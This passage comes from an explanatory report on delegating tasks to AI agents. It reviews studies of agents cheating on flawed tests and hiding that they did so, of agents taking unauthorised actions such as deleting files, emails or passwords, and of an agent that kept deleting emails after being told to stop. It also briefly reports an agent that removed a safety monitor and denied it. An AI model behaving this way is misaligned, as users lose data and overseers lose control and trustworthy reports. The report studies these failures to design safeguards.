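| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 23 of 78 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 30 of 83 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 70 of 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 19 of 103 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 0 of 120 |

Sonnet 5.5 never cheated here but cheated on 43% of Ghosh's one-off tasks. The studies differ in task difficulty and prompt wording, among other things, and neither isolates the cause of the difference.

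Prompt wording alone can greatly affect how often a model cheats. Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time when a loose prompt asked it to follow the specification and pass all tests, but only 1% of the time under a strict prompt. On the more complex SWE-bench tasks, the strict prompt lowered its cheating rate only from 66% to 54%. Adding a formal way to give up and call for a human reduced the rate to 9%, although the same option did little for Claude Opus 4.1.

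When Ozer and Nti added a statement that the specification takes priority over a contradicting test and that reporting the conflict is acceptable, cheating stopped in all 280 attempts by seven models. An explicit ban doesn't always work so well. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found that banning cheating in hacking exercises reduced it from 33.0% to 8.5% across 22 models.

Adding a sentence to the prompt can also increase cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents similar problems with a faulty test and instructed them not to cheat on it. Agents cheated in 4 of 68 cases when the prompt had no statement about acceptance, and in 30 of 68 when it included a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted.

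These results support a charitable explanation, which is that a prompt saying both "follow the specification" and "the task is accepted when all tests pass" leaves open which matters more, and some models favour the tests. Two language models judged the reasoning behind the cheating attempts in Ozer and Nti's study, one of them GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also among the models tested. In 97% of the attempts, both found that the agent had recognised the conflict. The models' later reports count against the charitable explanation, because an agent that had merely misjudged the user's priorities would have no reason to hide its decision. Kimi K3 usually explained its decision, but Gemini 3.6 Flash never did, and GPT-5.6 Sol seldom did so clearly.

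### Incomplete tests and the Frontier Hazard Tracker

Contradictory tests are unusual, but incomplete ones are common. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 programming projects, from a small file reader to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as they would in real use. All the leading agents did almost perfectly on the visible tests and worse on the hidden ones, with larger gaps for smaller models. Zhao and colleagues use this gap to measure *reward hacking*, or getting a high score without achieving the intended goal. The measure may overstate the problem, because an agent that honestly tried to meet the specification but made a mistake combining two features would also widen the gap.

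Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 as a public record of safety tests, covers a wider range of behaviour. Its reward-hacking score, published for 20 models, is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. The scenarios use 11 simulated environments, and each variant runs five times.

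One of them closely resembles option C in the mailbox. An agent had to free space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

The rates below come from Gray Swan and from InternetUA's news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
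|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

A user choosing a model has good reason to care about a difference between 0.8% and 62.8%. The low scores are harder to interpret, because an average over scenarios hides how the cheating is distributed. An agent that scores 0.8% could cheat 0.8% of the time in every scenario, or 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24. An agent that scores 4.1% could cheat every time in one of the scenarios.

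### Why an average can understate the risk

Suppose two agents each do 1,000 tasks, and the test of success is flawed in 10 of them. One agent makes mistakes at random. The other exploits the flawed test in those 10 tasks and does the remaining 990 perfectly.

| | Mistakes at random | Exploits flawed tests |
|---|---|---|
| failure rate with sound tests | 1% | 0% |
| failure rate with flawed tests | 1% | 100% |
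| overall, with 1% of tests flawed | 1% | 1% |
| overall, with half of tests flawed | 1% | 50% |

The two agents have the same average failure rate on the original workload. A single probability describes the random agent well enough for a user to plan with it. For the other agent, the user needs to know the failure rate where the specification is weak, which is usually in places the user hasn't noticed.

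No real model is as extreme as the second agent, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash came close on Ozer and Nti's tasks. In refinement calculus terms, such a model makes an angelic choice for the goal "the tests pass", much like a search with an incomplete scorer. When passing the tests and meeting the user's goal require different actions, that choice has the effect of a demonic one. A specifier who suspects that a test is flawed should therefore treat the freedom it leaves the model as untrusted, even if the model does well on average.

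ImpossibleBench has the opposite bias. It overestimates how often models cheat in everyday work, because every task in it has tests that contradict the specification. If 2% of the tasks in a real project had such tests, a model that cheats on 76% of those tasks would cheat on about 1.5% of the project's tasks overall.

Failures may also cluster. In Vaid's experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' work. Among those that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. For the other models, one flawed check that accepts one cheat can change how a whole team behaves, so multiplying one agent's cheating rate by the number of agents would badly underestimate the damage.

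### Rare choices with high stakes

Opus 5.5 did not cheat in any of 120 attempts at Ozer and Nti's tasks, which is consistent with a true cheating rate of up to about 2.5%, at 95% confidence. A user with a document worth 10,000 points needs a rate below about 0.04%. The true rate could exceed 2.5% if the monitoring misses some cases. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reported that its estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating.

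Little was at stake in the tasks, too, since nobody needed the programs. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes in its headline the view that such cheating is a warning about settings where more is at stake. Treating it as a warning is reasonable, but good behavior on small tasks doesn't imply good behavior on important ones. One added sentence can change the rate from 6% to 44%, so a change in the stakes could plausibly raise or lower it too.

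Models need to be tested because what they say they would do can differ from what they do. Ozer and Nti presented each model with 200 written dilemmas that offered an honest option and a shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the shortcut in these dilemmas, but it cheated in 86% of its coding attempts.

More trials would narrow the statistical uncertainty. The 600 attempts in Ozer and Nti's main experiment cost $14.23, so the 7,500 that the owner of the 10,000-point document needs would cost less than $200. It is much harder to write thousands of tasks that resemble the rare choice closely enough for the result to apply to it.

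## Experiments and recorded cases of agents exceeding their authority

Suppose the user tells the mailbox agent to use only options A and B, but the agent has full access to the account. A demonic analysis of the permitted options doesn't cover a forbidden option C, which the agent can still take. Unless something outside the model blocks C, the user's safety depends on how reliably the agent stays within its authority, which can only be learned by observing the agent.

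An agent can overstep without causing any damage. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to suggest which messages in her work inbox she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. None of them mattered, so the agent would pass a test that checks only for damage. But it made the decisions for her when she had asked for suggestions.

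### AuthorizationBench

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, AuthorizationBench, that counts overstepping whether or not it does damage. Each task has an *authorization contract* with three parts:

- The *instruction* is the user's request in ordinary language.
- The *completion criteria* define what finishing the task means. Meeting one of them is enough.
- The *out-of-authorization actions* are specific actions that the user did not permit. Taking any one of them counts as overstepping.

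In one task, a user asks an agent to find out why a program won't compile and to consult a forum. The agent posts some of the user's sensitive code on the forum under the user's name, then reports the correct fix. Although the fix is correct, the agent overstepped because the user never authorized it to post.

The researchers collected 44 real cases of overstepping from social media, forums, news reports, legal and policy documents, and research papers. They turned each case into a task with simulated services, then varied the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure to get 286 tasks in ten areas of life and work. Every task contains some pressure to overstep, which can be ordinary, such as a vague instruction or a shortcut that saves several steps, or malicious, such as a planted file containing instructions for the agent.

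The test environment doesn't block the forbidden actions, and the agent can always complete the task without them. The agent can also contact a simulated user, who answers questions and rejects any forbidden action the agent proposes but doesn't otherwise intervene.

Zhang and colleagues tested four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3), each with low and high reasoning effort, in three *harnesses*, the programs that give a model its tools and carry out its actions. Each of the 24 configurations ran 286 tasks, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3. A language model judged the runs, and a human who checked 100 of them agreed with 97 of its verdicts on overstepping.

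Of the 6,327 runs that completed the task, 19.1% included a forbidden action, so completing the task did not show that an agent had stayed within its authority.

| Comparison | Runs with overstepping | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| low / high reasoning effort | 19.3% / 19.1% | same tasks |
| direct harm / no direct harm | 17.9% / 20.8% | 91 matched pairs of tasks |
| ordinary pressure / malicious injection | 23.5% / 17.6% | 87 matched pairs of tasks |
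| agent consulted the user / did not | 14.0% / 21.6% | the agent's own choice |

More reasoning made almost no difference overall. It lowered the rate of overstepping by up to 5.9 percentage points in some combinations of model and harness and raised it by up to 5.6 in others, but none of these changes was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. This counts against the idea that agents overstep mainly because they think too little. It is also unclear whether agents took more care when overstepping would cause direct harm, such as losing money or exposing private data, because chance could explain that difference too.

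The difference between ordinary and malicious pressure is much less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). A plausible explanation is that developers train models to resist planted commands, whereas a vague instruction looks like part of the job. Defences that track untrusted text, such as the labels in the LLMbda calculus, wouldn't help with a vague instruction, because it comes from the user and the system rightly trusts it.

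### Does asking the user prevent overstepping?

Agents consulted the simulated user before completing the task in 31.8% of runs, and they overstepped less often in those runs. But the agents chose when to ask, and whatever made them ask may also have made them careful. If a task's limits are easy to notice, an agent is more likely both to ask about them and to respect them. Requiring an agent to ask might then help little on tasks with less obvious limits.

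After Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and area of the task, the odds of overstepping were still 40% lower in runs with a consultation. The adjustment can't account for differences between tasks in the same area, such as how noticeable the limits are. A direct test would require the agent to ask in a randomly chosen half of the runs.

The simulated user may also make asking look more effective than it is. It has one fixed intention and is scripted to refuse every forbidden action, whereas real users change their minds and get tired of answering questions. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, cite a figure from Anthropic that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission requests. Many of those requests may well deserve approval, but a user who almost always says yes could easily approve a bad one. Zhang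 and colleagues say that studies with real users are needed before anyone treats the association as a causal benefit.

### DelegationBench

An agent that asked about everything would rarely overstep, but it would save the user little work. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests whether models can tell when a question is worth asking. Each of its 156 short scenarios contains an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse.

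The benchmark includes 48 pairs of scenarios, each pair meant to differ in one feature: whether the user requested the action, how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone can undo the action, or whether other people will see the result. In one pair, the user asks for generated files in a downloads folder to be cleaned up. The proposed action in one scenario moves a thumbnail image to the trash, where it can be recovered for 30 days, and in the other deletes it permanently.

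Ten models each judged all 156 scenarios five times, for 7,800 judgments. Their answers matched the majority view of three student annotators between 50.6% and 73.4% of the time. The right answer was often debatable, since all three annotators agreed on only 79 scenarios.

High agreement with the annotators doesn't show that a model responds to the right features of a scenario. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a crude rule that looks for certain words, such as ones that suggest risk. The rule agreed with the annotators 69.1% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models, but its answer changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. The models' rates of acting changed in the expected direction in 22 to 34 of the pairs.

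Models reacted most strongly to whether the user had requested the action. When the instruction no longer requested it, their rate of acting fell by 78 to 100 percentage points. Making the action irreversible lowered the rate by 17 to 63 points, depending on the model. From these answers alone, the models would seem quite cautious about exceeding their authority.

Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks with simulated tools, in which the agent could always stop and ask the user. Every model asked less often than its judgments had suggested. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the model that had agreed most with the annotators, chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgments but asked the user in only 4.2% of the tasks. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the rate fell from 40.0% to 6.7%.

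The cause of the drop is unclear because several things changed at once. The tasks didn't show the proposed action or mention permission, and they used a different answer format. A model could also have chosen a milder action that didn't require a question. Even so, a model's answers about hypothetical actions don't reliably predict what it will do, as Ozer and Nti's written dilemmas also suggested.

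Three of the models did much better when Pochampally gave them written policies that settled whether to act or ask. They scored between 97.3% and 100%, averaged over the two kinds of case, and all six of their mistakes were unnecessary questions. The models therefore seem to have struggled in the main test because their authority was unclear, not because they couldn't follow rules, at least in short tasks where the model can see the rule.

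### Overeager coding agents

Unclear authority is common in clean-up jobs. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents to tidy a folder of five files. Two files were junk, two belonged to the project, and the fifth was an old settings file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest, but three of the four agents deleted the password file. Like option C in the mailbox, the deletion was compatible with the request but lost something the user needed.

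One benchmark counts an action as *overeager* if the user didn't authorize it and it either changes something or reads a sensitive file. Each of its 500 scenarios contains traps that software can check, such as whether the password file is gone. A scenario was included only if a scripted cautious agent could finish the task without setting off a trap and a scripted overeager agent would set off at least one. In about 7,500 runs across 15 combinations of harness and model, agents set off a trap 10.8% of the time on average.

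The rates depended heavily on the harness. They ranged from 0.2% to 4.5% in OpenHands, which is set up to ask before continuing, and from 5.4% to 27.7% in the three harnesses that were more permissive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 1.1% in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code.

Qu and colleagues also tested how much stating the limits helps. In a pilot with 76 scenarios, they gave Claude Code each task twice, with and without a paragraph on what the user consented to. Removing the paragraph raised the overeager rate from 0.0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6, and by 17.2 and 11.9 percentage points with two other models.

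The 17-point effect is probably close to the maximum, because the researchers picked the pilot scenarios by hand. In the full benchmark, where the wording, files and traps also varied, the effect for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 points. Stating the limits seems to help, as it did in DelegationBench, but how much it helps depends heavily on the task.

The 10.8% average may be somewhat too high. A person rechecked 50 runs and found that the software had flagged every overeager one, but about a quarter of the runs it flagged were false alarms, all from one of the 24 types of scenario.

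### Recorded cases

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected her email to OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer and can manage email and calendars. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

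Yue tried to stop the agent from her phone. Screenshots described by Willison (2026) show that she sent it three messages within about two minutes, each telling it to stop, while it kept running commands to clear the inbox. She had to run to the computer and shut down the agent's processes there.

The same set-up had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. According to Yue, the real inbox was large enough to trigger *compaction*, in which an agent compresses its record of a long session to make room for more. The compressed record no longer contained her instruction. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that she called the episode a "rookie mistake".

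A lost instruction would explain why the deletions began, but not why they continued after messages telling the agent to stop. Yue also didn't know whether a "be proactive" instruction had contributed. She had deleted every one she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one.

If her explanation is right, an agent can break a clear rule because the rule has dropped out of the text the model works from. The agent's success with the small inbox was weak evidence that it would follow the rule with the large one, because the small inbox never triggered compaction. A connection that let the agent read mail but not delete it would have protected the messages even if the rule was lost.

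Short experiments can easily miss this kind of failure. AuthorizationBench stops each run after about five minutes or 35 turns, and Zhang and colleagues warn that it may not reveal problems that take days or repeated sessions to emerge. In some of its tasks, however, a large collection of material can crowd out an early detail.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs in a July 2026 cyber evaluation, according to its *Incident Report*. The conditions were deliberately permissive, and AISI cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

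One well-documented case proves that an agent can exceed its authority, and the details may show how. But we can't tell from Yue's case how often this happens, because nobody knows how many other agents had the same access to an inbox and followed instructions. Some cases also get more publicity than others. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that Yue's post had close to 10 million views by early March. Her job in AI safety was a large part of the story. An agent that archives a few newsletters against instructions will rarely make the news, and its user may never notice.

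This selection also affects AuthorizationBench because it started from reported cases. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their 44 cases may reflect which failures people document and share.

### Why the rates are not interchangeable

Experiments produce rates, but each rate depends on how the researchers chose the tasks and what they counted, as two further studies show.

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) searched for overeager behaviour more actively than the earlier study, which used fixed scenarios. The software ran each combination of agent and model 500 times, using earlier results to favour the kinds of scenario that most often caused overstepping. It also added small pressures to the requests or files. Agents were overeager in 19.5% of 10,000 runs. The researchers call this an "elicitation rate, not prevalence", meaning it measures how often their method provokes the behaviour,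 not how common it is in ordinary work.

Ji and colleagues focused on vague instructions. They wrote 32 versions of each of 69 maintenance tasks for software and servers, and most versions left something unclear. For example, one might refer to "the old one" when several items fit. Agents changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the agent and model.

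| Study | What counts as overstepping | Choice of tasks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | an action on the task's forbidden list | real cases of overstepping and variations on them | 19.2% |
| Qu and colleagues, fixed scenarios | setting off a trap | scenarios that separate cautious from overeager agents | 10.8% |
| Qu and colleagues, SNARE | setting off a trap, or any unrequested file added or removed | steered towards scenarios that cause overstepping | 19.5% |
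| Ji and colleagues | wrong target, or a broader action than necessary | mostly unclear instructions | 55.8–67.8% |

The 19.2% and 19.5% figures are similar by coincidence. One comes from a fixed set of tasks in ten areas, and the other comes from a search for failures in coding work, which used a different definition of failure.

The denominator used to calculate the rate of overstepping can vary even within one paper. In their abstract, Ji and colleagues report shares of all runs, but in their introduction they report shares of the runs in which the agent acted. If an agent acts in 80 of 100 runs and oversteps in 48, its rate is 48% by the first measure and 60% by the second.

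A change of method can also reverse a ranking. Both studies of overeager agents tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same four harnesses:

| Harness | Fixed scenarios | SNARE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |

OpenHands had the highest rate in SNARE but the lowest in the other study. SNARE's broader definition may be one reason, because it counts an extra file even if the user would have been happy to have it. Differences in scenarios and agent setup could also have contributed. A buyer could reach opposite conclusions about OpenHands depending on which study they read.

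The studies' results also differ on whether the harness or the model matters more. The harness mattered more in both studies of overeager agents, but the model mattered more in AuthorizationBench, where average rates ranged from 15.4% to 23.7% across models and only from 18.1% to 19.7% across harnesses.

None of the four studies sampled the tasks that people give to agents in everyday work. Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them. But every task in their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, contains a pressure to overstep, and 118 of the 286 contain a malicious injection, so the everyday rate could be much lower, as it could for ImpossibleBench. It could also be higher, because AuthorizationBench counts only the forbidden actions on its list and long jobs give an agent more chances to overstep.

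The published rates range from 0.2% for one model in OpenHands to 67.8% in the study of vague instructions. A mailbox owner who can accept a risk of about 4% could find a figure to support either decision. Trials with the model, harness and instructions the owner would use, on a copy of the mailbox large enough to trigger compaction, would give a more useful estimate.

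## Writing specifications that mark which choices are trusted

After such trials, a mailbox owner knows which choices the agent handles well. In the specification, the owner can then mark each open choice as either one where they trust the agent to choose well or one where they have made sure that any option is acceptable. Developers of language models already publish documents that set out how much latitude their models have across all users, and researchers have proposed formats for specifying latitude in a single task.

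### Firm limits and judgment in the Model Spec

Since 2024, OpenAI has published a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values. The models should stay faithful to what people intend, do as little harm as possible, be honest and open, support people's ability to decide for themselves, and act with care. OpenAI announced the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explaining that its models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't cover. OpenAI doesn't call any choice angelic or demonic, so those labels are an interpretation.

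Under OpenAI's Model Spec, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Each rule also has a level of authority. In the October 2025 version, nobody could override a "root" rule, users could explicitly lift a "user-level" default, and context alone could lift a "guideline" (OpenAI, 2025). For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly permitted swearing. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) finds this hierarchy basically unchanged in the new version.

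OpenAI's root rules are few and mostly forbid things, such as contributing to catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules in the new rulebook are still defaults that users and developers can change. The model has trusted latitude where neither a rule nor an instruction settles a choice, because OpenAI counts on its judgment there.

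Why write so many defaults if the model has good judgment? OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published before the reorganisation, gives several reasons, three of which match the conditions for treating an AI as an ally:

- Intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs between values to make, so a capable model may still not share the specifier's goal.
- A model sees only the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation.
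- Some models can't reliably work out the right behaviour from general principles, although OpenAI considers this less of a problem than it used to be.

Better models may remove the third reason but not the first two. OpenAI adds that written rules make behaviour predictable and give the public something definite to criticise.

The new version also limits what the model may use its judgment for. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns equally against a model that follows instructions only literally and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of regret as a decision the user has already made. OpenAI therefore trusts the model to choose means and to raise doubts about the user's ends, but the user chooses the ends.

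### Limits that are only instructions

A firm limit in the Spec is an instruction that the model can breach. In Back and von Wright's terms, it is an obligation on the model, not a blocked option. One example is a new section that, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), requires the model to stay correctable and not to evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. Constantin notes that a week before OpenAI published that section, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

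OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. In its tests against an earlier version of the Spec, its later GPT-5 models mostly had compliance scores in the "mid-to-high 80s". *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 published statements about behaviour and found compliance gaps of up to 20% across providers. Neither figure measures compliance with a particular rule. A user who relies on a firm limit to protect something valuable should therefore still count the forbidden action among the things the agent might do, unless another part of the system blocks it. OpenAI describes the Spec as one of several layers of protection, including monitoring and policy enforcement.

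In the 2025 version, a model should default to inaction when it finds two root rules in conflict. This fills a gap in the calculus, where a demonic choice with no permitted option becomes a miracle and the calculation doesn't show what will happen. Inaction is a good default for the mailbox, because a full mailbox is only a nuisance, but it would be a bad one for the water tank if the valve were open.

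In the second provision, on side effects, OpenAI asks the model to avoid irreversible actions, keep its actions in proportion to the task and prevent bad surprises, and to weigh all this against finishing quickly. Mowshowitz reports that the October version moved this principle from the root level to the user level, so a user can now explicitly waive it. Someone who tells an agent not to worry about side effects may waive more of these protections than they intend.

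Under a new root rule, the model should also treat side effects as real, even in what looks like a test, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise. If models followed this rule reliably, their behaviour in trials would be better evidence of how they would behave in real mailboxes.

Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's Model Spec as principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's counterpart, the constitution for Claude, as centred on character and virtue. He thinks the October revision widened the contrast. In this report's terms, relying on character is a way to make trusted latitude safer, since a good character is supposed to guide the choices that no rule anticipates, but a barrier is still needed where one bad choice would be intolerable.

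### Delegation envelopes

Companies write such documents for millions of users, none of whose mailboxes they have seen. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose a format for individual tasks, the *delegation envelope*. This is a set of actions that a person or organisation has authorised in advance. An action belongs to the envelope if it meets four conditions:

- It fits what the user actually asked for.
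- It relies on information the agent may use.
- It follows a permitted method.
- The agent has the authority to take it.

The agent acts without asking when a choice is inside the envelope, asks when it is at the boundary, and refers the matter to someone with more authority or does nothing when it is outside.

The main example is a request to rebook a business trip because the meeting has moved. The agent may act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. It can then reserve a fare and draft a message to the traveller. It should ask about an increase close to the limit, and it must not change an international trip without approval.

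The formal definition sorts actions only into those inside the envelope and those outside it. Whoever writes an envelope therefore has to decide what counts as the boundary, for instance by requiring the AI to ask about any increase between $180 and $200.

An envelope specifies what the agent is authorised to do, but not whether the user is relying on its judgment. Two flights may both meet the travel policy even though one involves a six-hour wait. If the traveller would accept either, the choice can stay untrusted. If the traveller is counting on the agent to avoid the wait, the choice is trusted, and the envelope needs a label to record this.

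Often nobody can be sure that an action meets all four conditions. In a second version of the definition, an action belongs to the envelope if the probability that it meets them reaches a threshold, and the threshold never falls as the action becomes more serious. Armesto and Kolb do not specify the threshold, but the earlier point values suggest one. Suppose an action gains 4 points if the user would have authorised it and loses L points if not. Acting is better than doing nothing if the probability of authorisation is above L/(L + 4).

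Being able to ask the user raises the threshold for acting. If a question loses the user half a point and the user always answers correctly, acting is better than asking only if the expected loss, L times the probability that the action is unauthorised, is below half a point.

| Loss if unauthorised | Threshold for acting instead of doing nothing | Threshold for acting instead of asking |
|---|---|---|
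| 1 point | 20% | 50% |
| 95 points (option C, document worth 100) | 96% | 99.5% |
| 9,995 points (option C, document worth 10,000) | 99.96% | 99.995% |

If the agent estimates the probability, the user is trusting it to know how uncertain it is, and an overconfident agent will let itself do too much. With a threshold of 99.995%, even a small error in the estimate matters, and blocking an option protects the user much better than a probability threshold does.

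Armesto and Kolb also point out that authorising each step doesn't authorise every combination. An employee might be allowed to draft payments and approve them, but not to do both for the same payment. An envelope therefore needs rules for whole sequences, such as the forbidden pairs in Muruaga's gateway. Armesto and Kolb propose ways to test their framework but report no experiments.

### The delegated-autonomy boundary

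Software engineers usually specify what a system should produce. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, argue that an agent also needs a specification of what it may do, under whose authority, and when control returns to a person. These decisions are often scattered across prompts, tool settings and scripts. Arora and colleagues propose recording them in two documents.

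The team first completes the *Agency Justification Record* to decide whether the task needs an agent at all. Its six criteria include whether the steps are hard to plan in advance, whether someone can limit the harm, and whether the team has named a measurable improvement that would justify the extra complexity. In one example, a proposed code-review agent fails four of the six because its task is mostly predictable and it only needs to read the code. The record recommends a simpler system that prompts a model without giving it an agent's freedom.

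For tasks that pass, an *Agentic Delegation Policy* covers the agent's purpose, authority, memory, coordination with others, safety checks and future changes. Authority has three tiers. Arora and colleagues illustrate them with a group of agents that prepares hospital patients for discharge:

| Tier | The agents' role | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| autonomous | act without review | read the chart and compare lists of medication |
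| advisory | propose, then wait for approval | draft discharge instructions for a clinician |
| prohibited | never act, whatever the instructions | sign the discharge order |

The policy must also state when the agents stop, for example after a maximum number of attempts or when a clinician takes over. Arora and colleagues say that omitting such conditions is a common source of runaway behaviour. A stop condition also closes the gap in the contract theory that lets a user formally succeed if an untrusted agent never finishes.

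Two experienced practitioners helped shape the documents, but nobody has yet tested them on real systems. The first document gives reason to doubt that the mailbox needs an agent for option A, since a short script could move the largest attachments to the backup. An agent is worth having mainly for option B, because telling a promotion from a message the user wants takes some judgment.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind take a broader view. They treat delegation as a series of decisions that transfer authority, responsibility and accountability as well as work, and they include cases where an AI delegates to another AI or to a person. They suggest that a delegator consider, among other things, how easy the result is to verify and how far it can be reversed.

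### The mailbox task, written out

In the mailbox task, the user wants at least 3 GB of free space and must not lose the signed document. Before the agent starts, the user moves the document to a protected folder and arranges the following limits on the mail server and the backup:

- The agent can't change anything in the protected folder.
- The server keeps deleted messages for 30 days in a recovery area that doesn't count towards the storage limit. The agent can't empty this area.
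- The server removes an attachment only after checking that the backup has an identical copy. The agent can add files to the backup but can't delete or overwrite them.
- The agent can delete at most 4 GB of messages in one job. It has no password and no permission to send mail.

The instruction to the agent can then be short: "Free at least 3 GB. Move attachments to the backup, delete promotions, or do both. Leave anything I might still want. If that isn't enough, show me a list of old mail I could delete. Stop once you have freed 3 GB, or after two hours, and tell me what you removed."

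This leaves three choices open:

| | Method | Messages to delete as promotions | Old mail (option C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | the agent | the agent | the user |
| Permitted options | A, B or both | any promotions, up to 4 GB | delete or keep each message on the agent's list |
| What the chooser knows | message sizes and free space in the backup | the text of each message, but not the user's plans | sender, date, subject and size |
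| What must hold for every option | the document exists, and the user can recover whatever the agent removes | the same | the list contains nothing from the protected folder |
| What is left to judgment | how to reach 3 GB quickly | which messages the user would miss | which old messages are still useful |
| How someone checks it | the server's reading of free space | the user looks at 50 deleted messages, picked at random, within 30 days | the user reads the list before deleting anything |
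| If no option is permitted | show the user the list of old mail | delete nothing | keep the mail and report how much space is still missing |

The instruction permits the agent to delete only promotions, but the server can't distinguish promotions from other messages. The demonic calculation therefore has to account for the deletion of any messages outside the protected folder, up to 4 GB. A document in the protected folder survives whichever set the agent picks, so the weakest precondition for "the document exists" is that the document is in that folder at the start.

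The demonic calculation gives "false" for "at least 3 GB free" because the agent might remove nothing. The angelic calculation succeeds if the mailbox contains enough attachments that fit in the backup, or enough promotions. The user therefore relies on the server for the document and on the agent for the space.

The server's limits would also hold if the agent lost its instruction during a long session, as Yue believed her agent had. The agent might then delete the wrong messages, but it still couldn't touch the protected folder or empty the recovery area.

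### A test for each choice

The same reasoning gives a test that a user can apply to any open choice:

1. *Is the limit enforced?* List everything the agent is technically able to do at this point, and cross out only what something outside the model blocks. Instructions don't remove anything from the list.
2. *How bad is the worst option left?* If the user could live with it, the choice is safe whoever makes it. The user can leave it untrusted and skip the remaining questions.
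3. *Can someone check the result, and can anyone undo it?* A check before the action takes effect turns a bad choice into a rejected proposal. A later check helps only if there is still time for a repair.
4. If none of this makes the worst option acceptable, the user has to rely on the chooser. That requires evidence that bad choices are rare enough for the stakes. Without it, the user should block the option or keep the choice.

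The third question combines checking and undoing because either may be useless alone. A 30-day recovery period doesn't help a user who notices the loss on day 40, and an accurate log doesn't restore a permanently deleted message. Tomašev and colleagues similarly argue that delegation can be "trustless" when the result is easy to verify, as a formal proof is, but that open-ended research is hard to verify and so needs either a highly trustworthy agent or expensive supervision.

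Applied to four choices, the test gives these results:

| Choice | Worst option that nothing blocks | Check and repair | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
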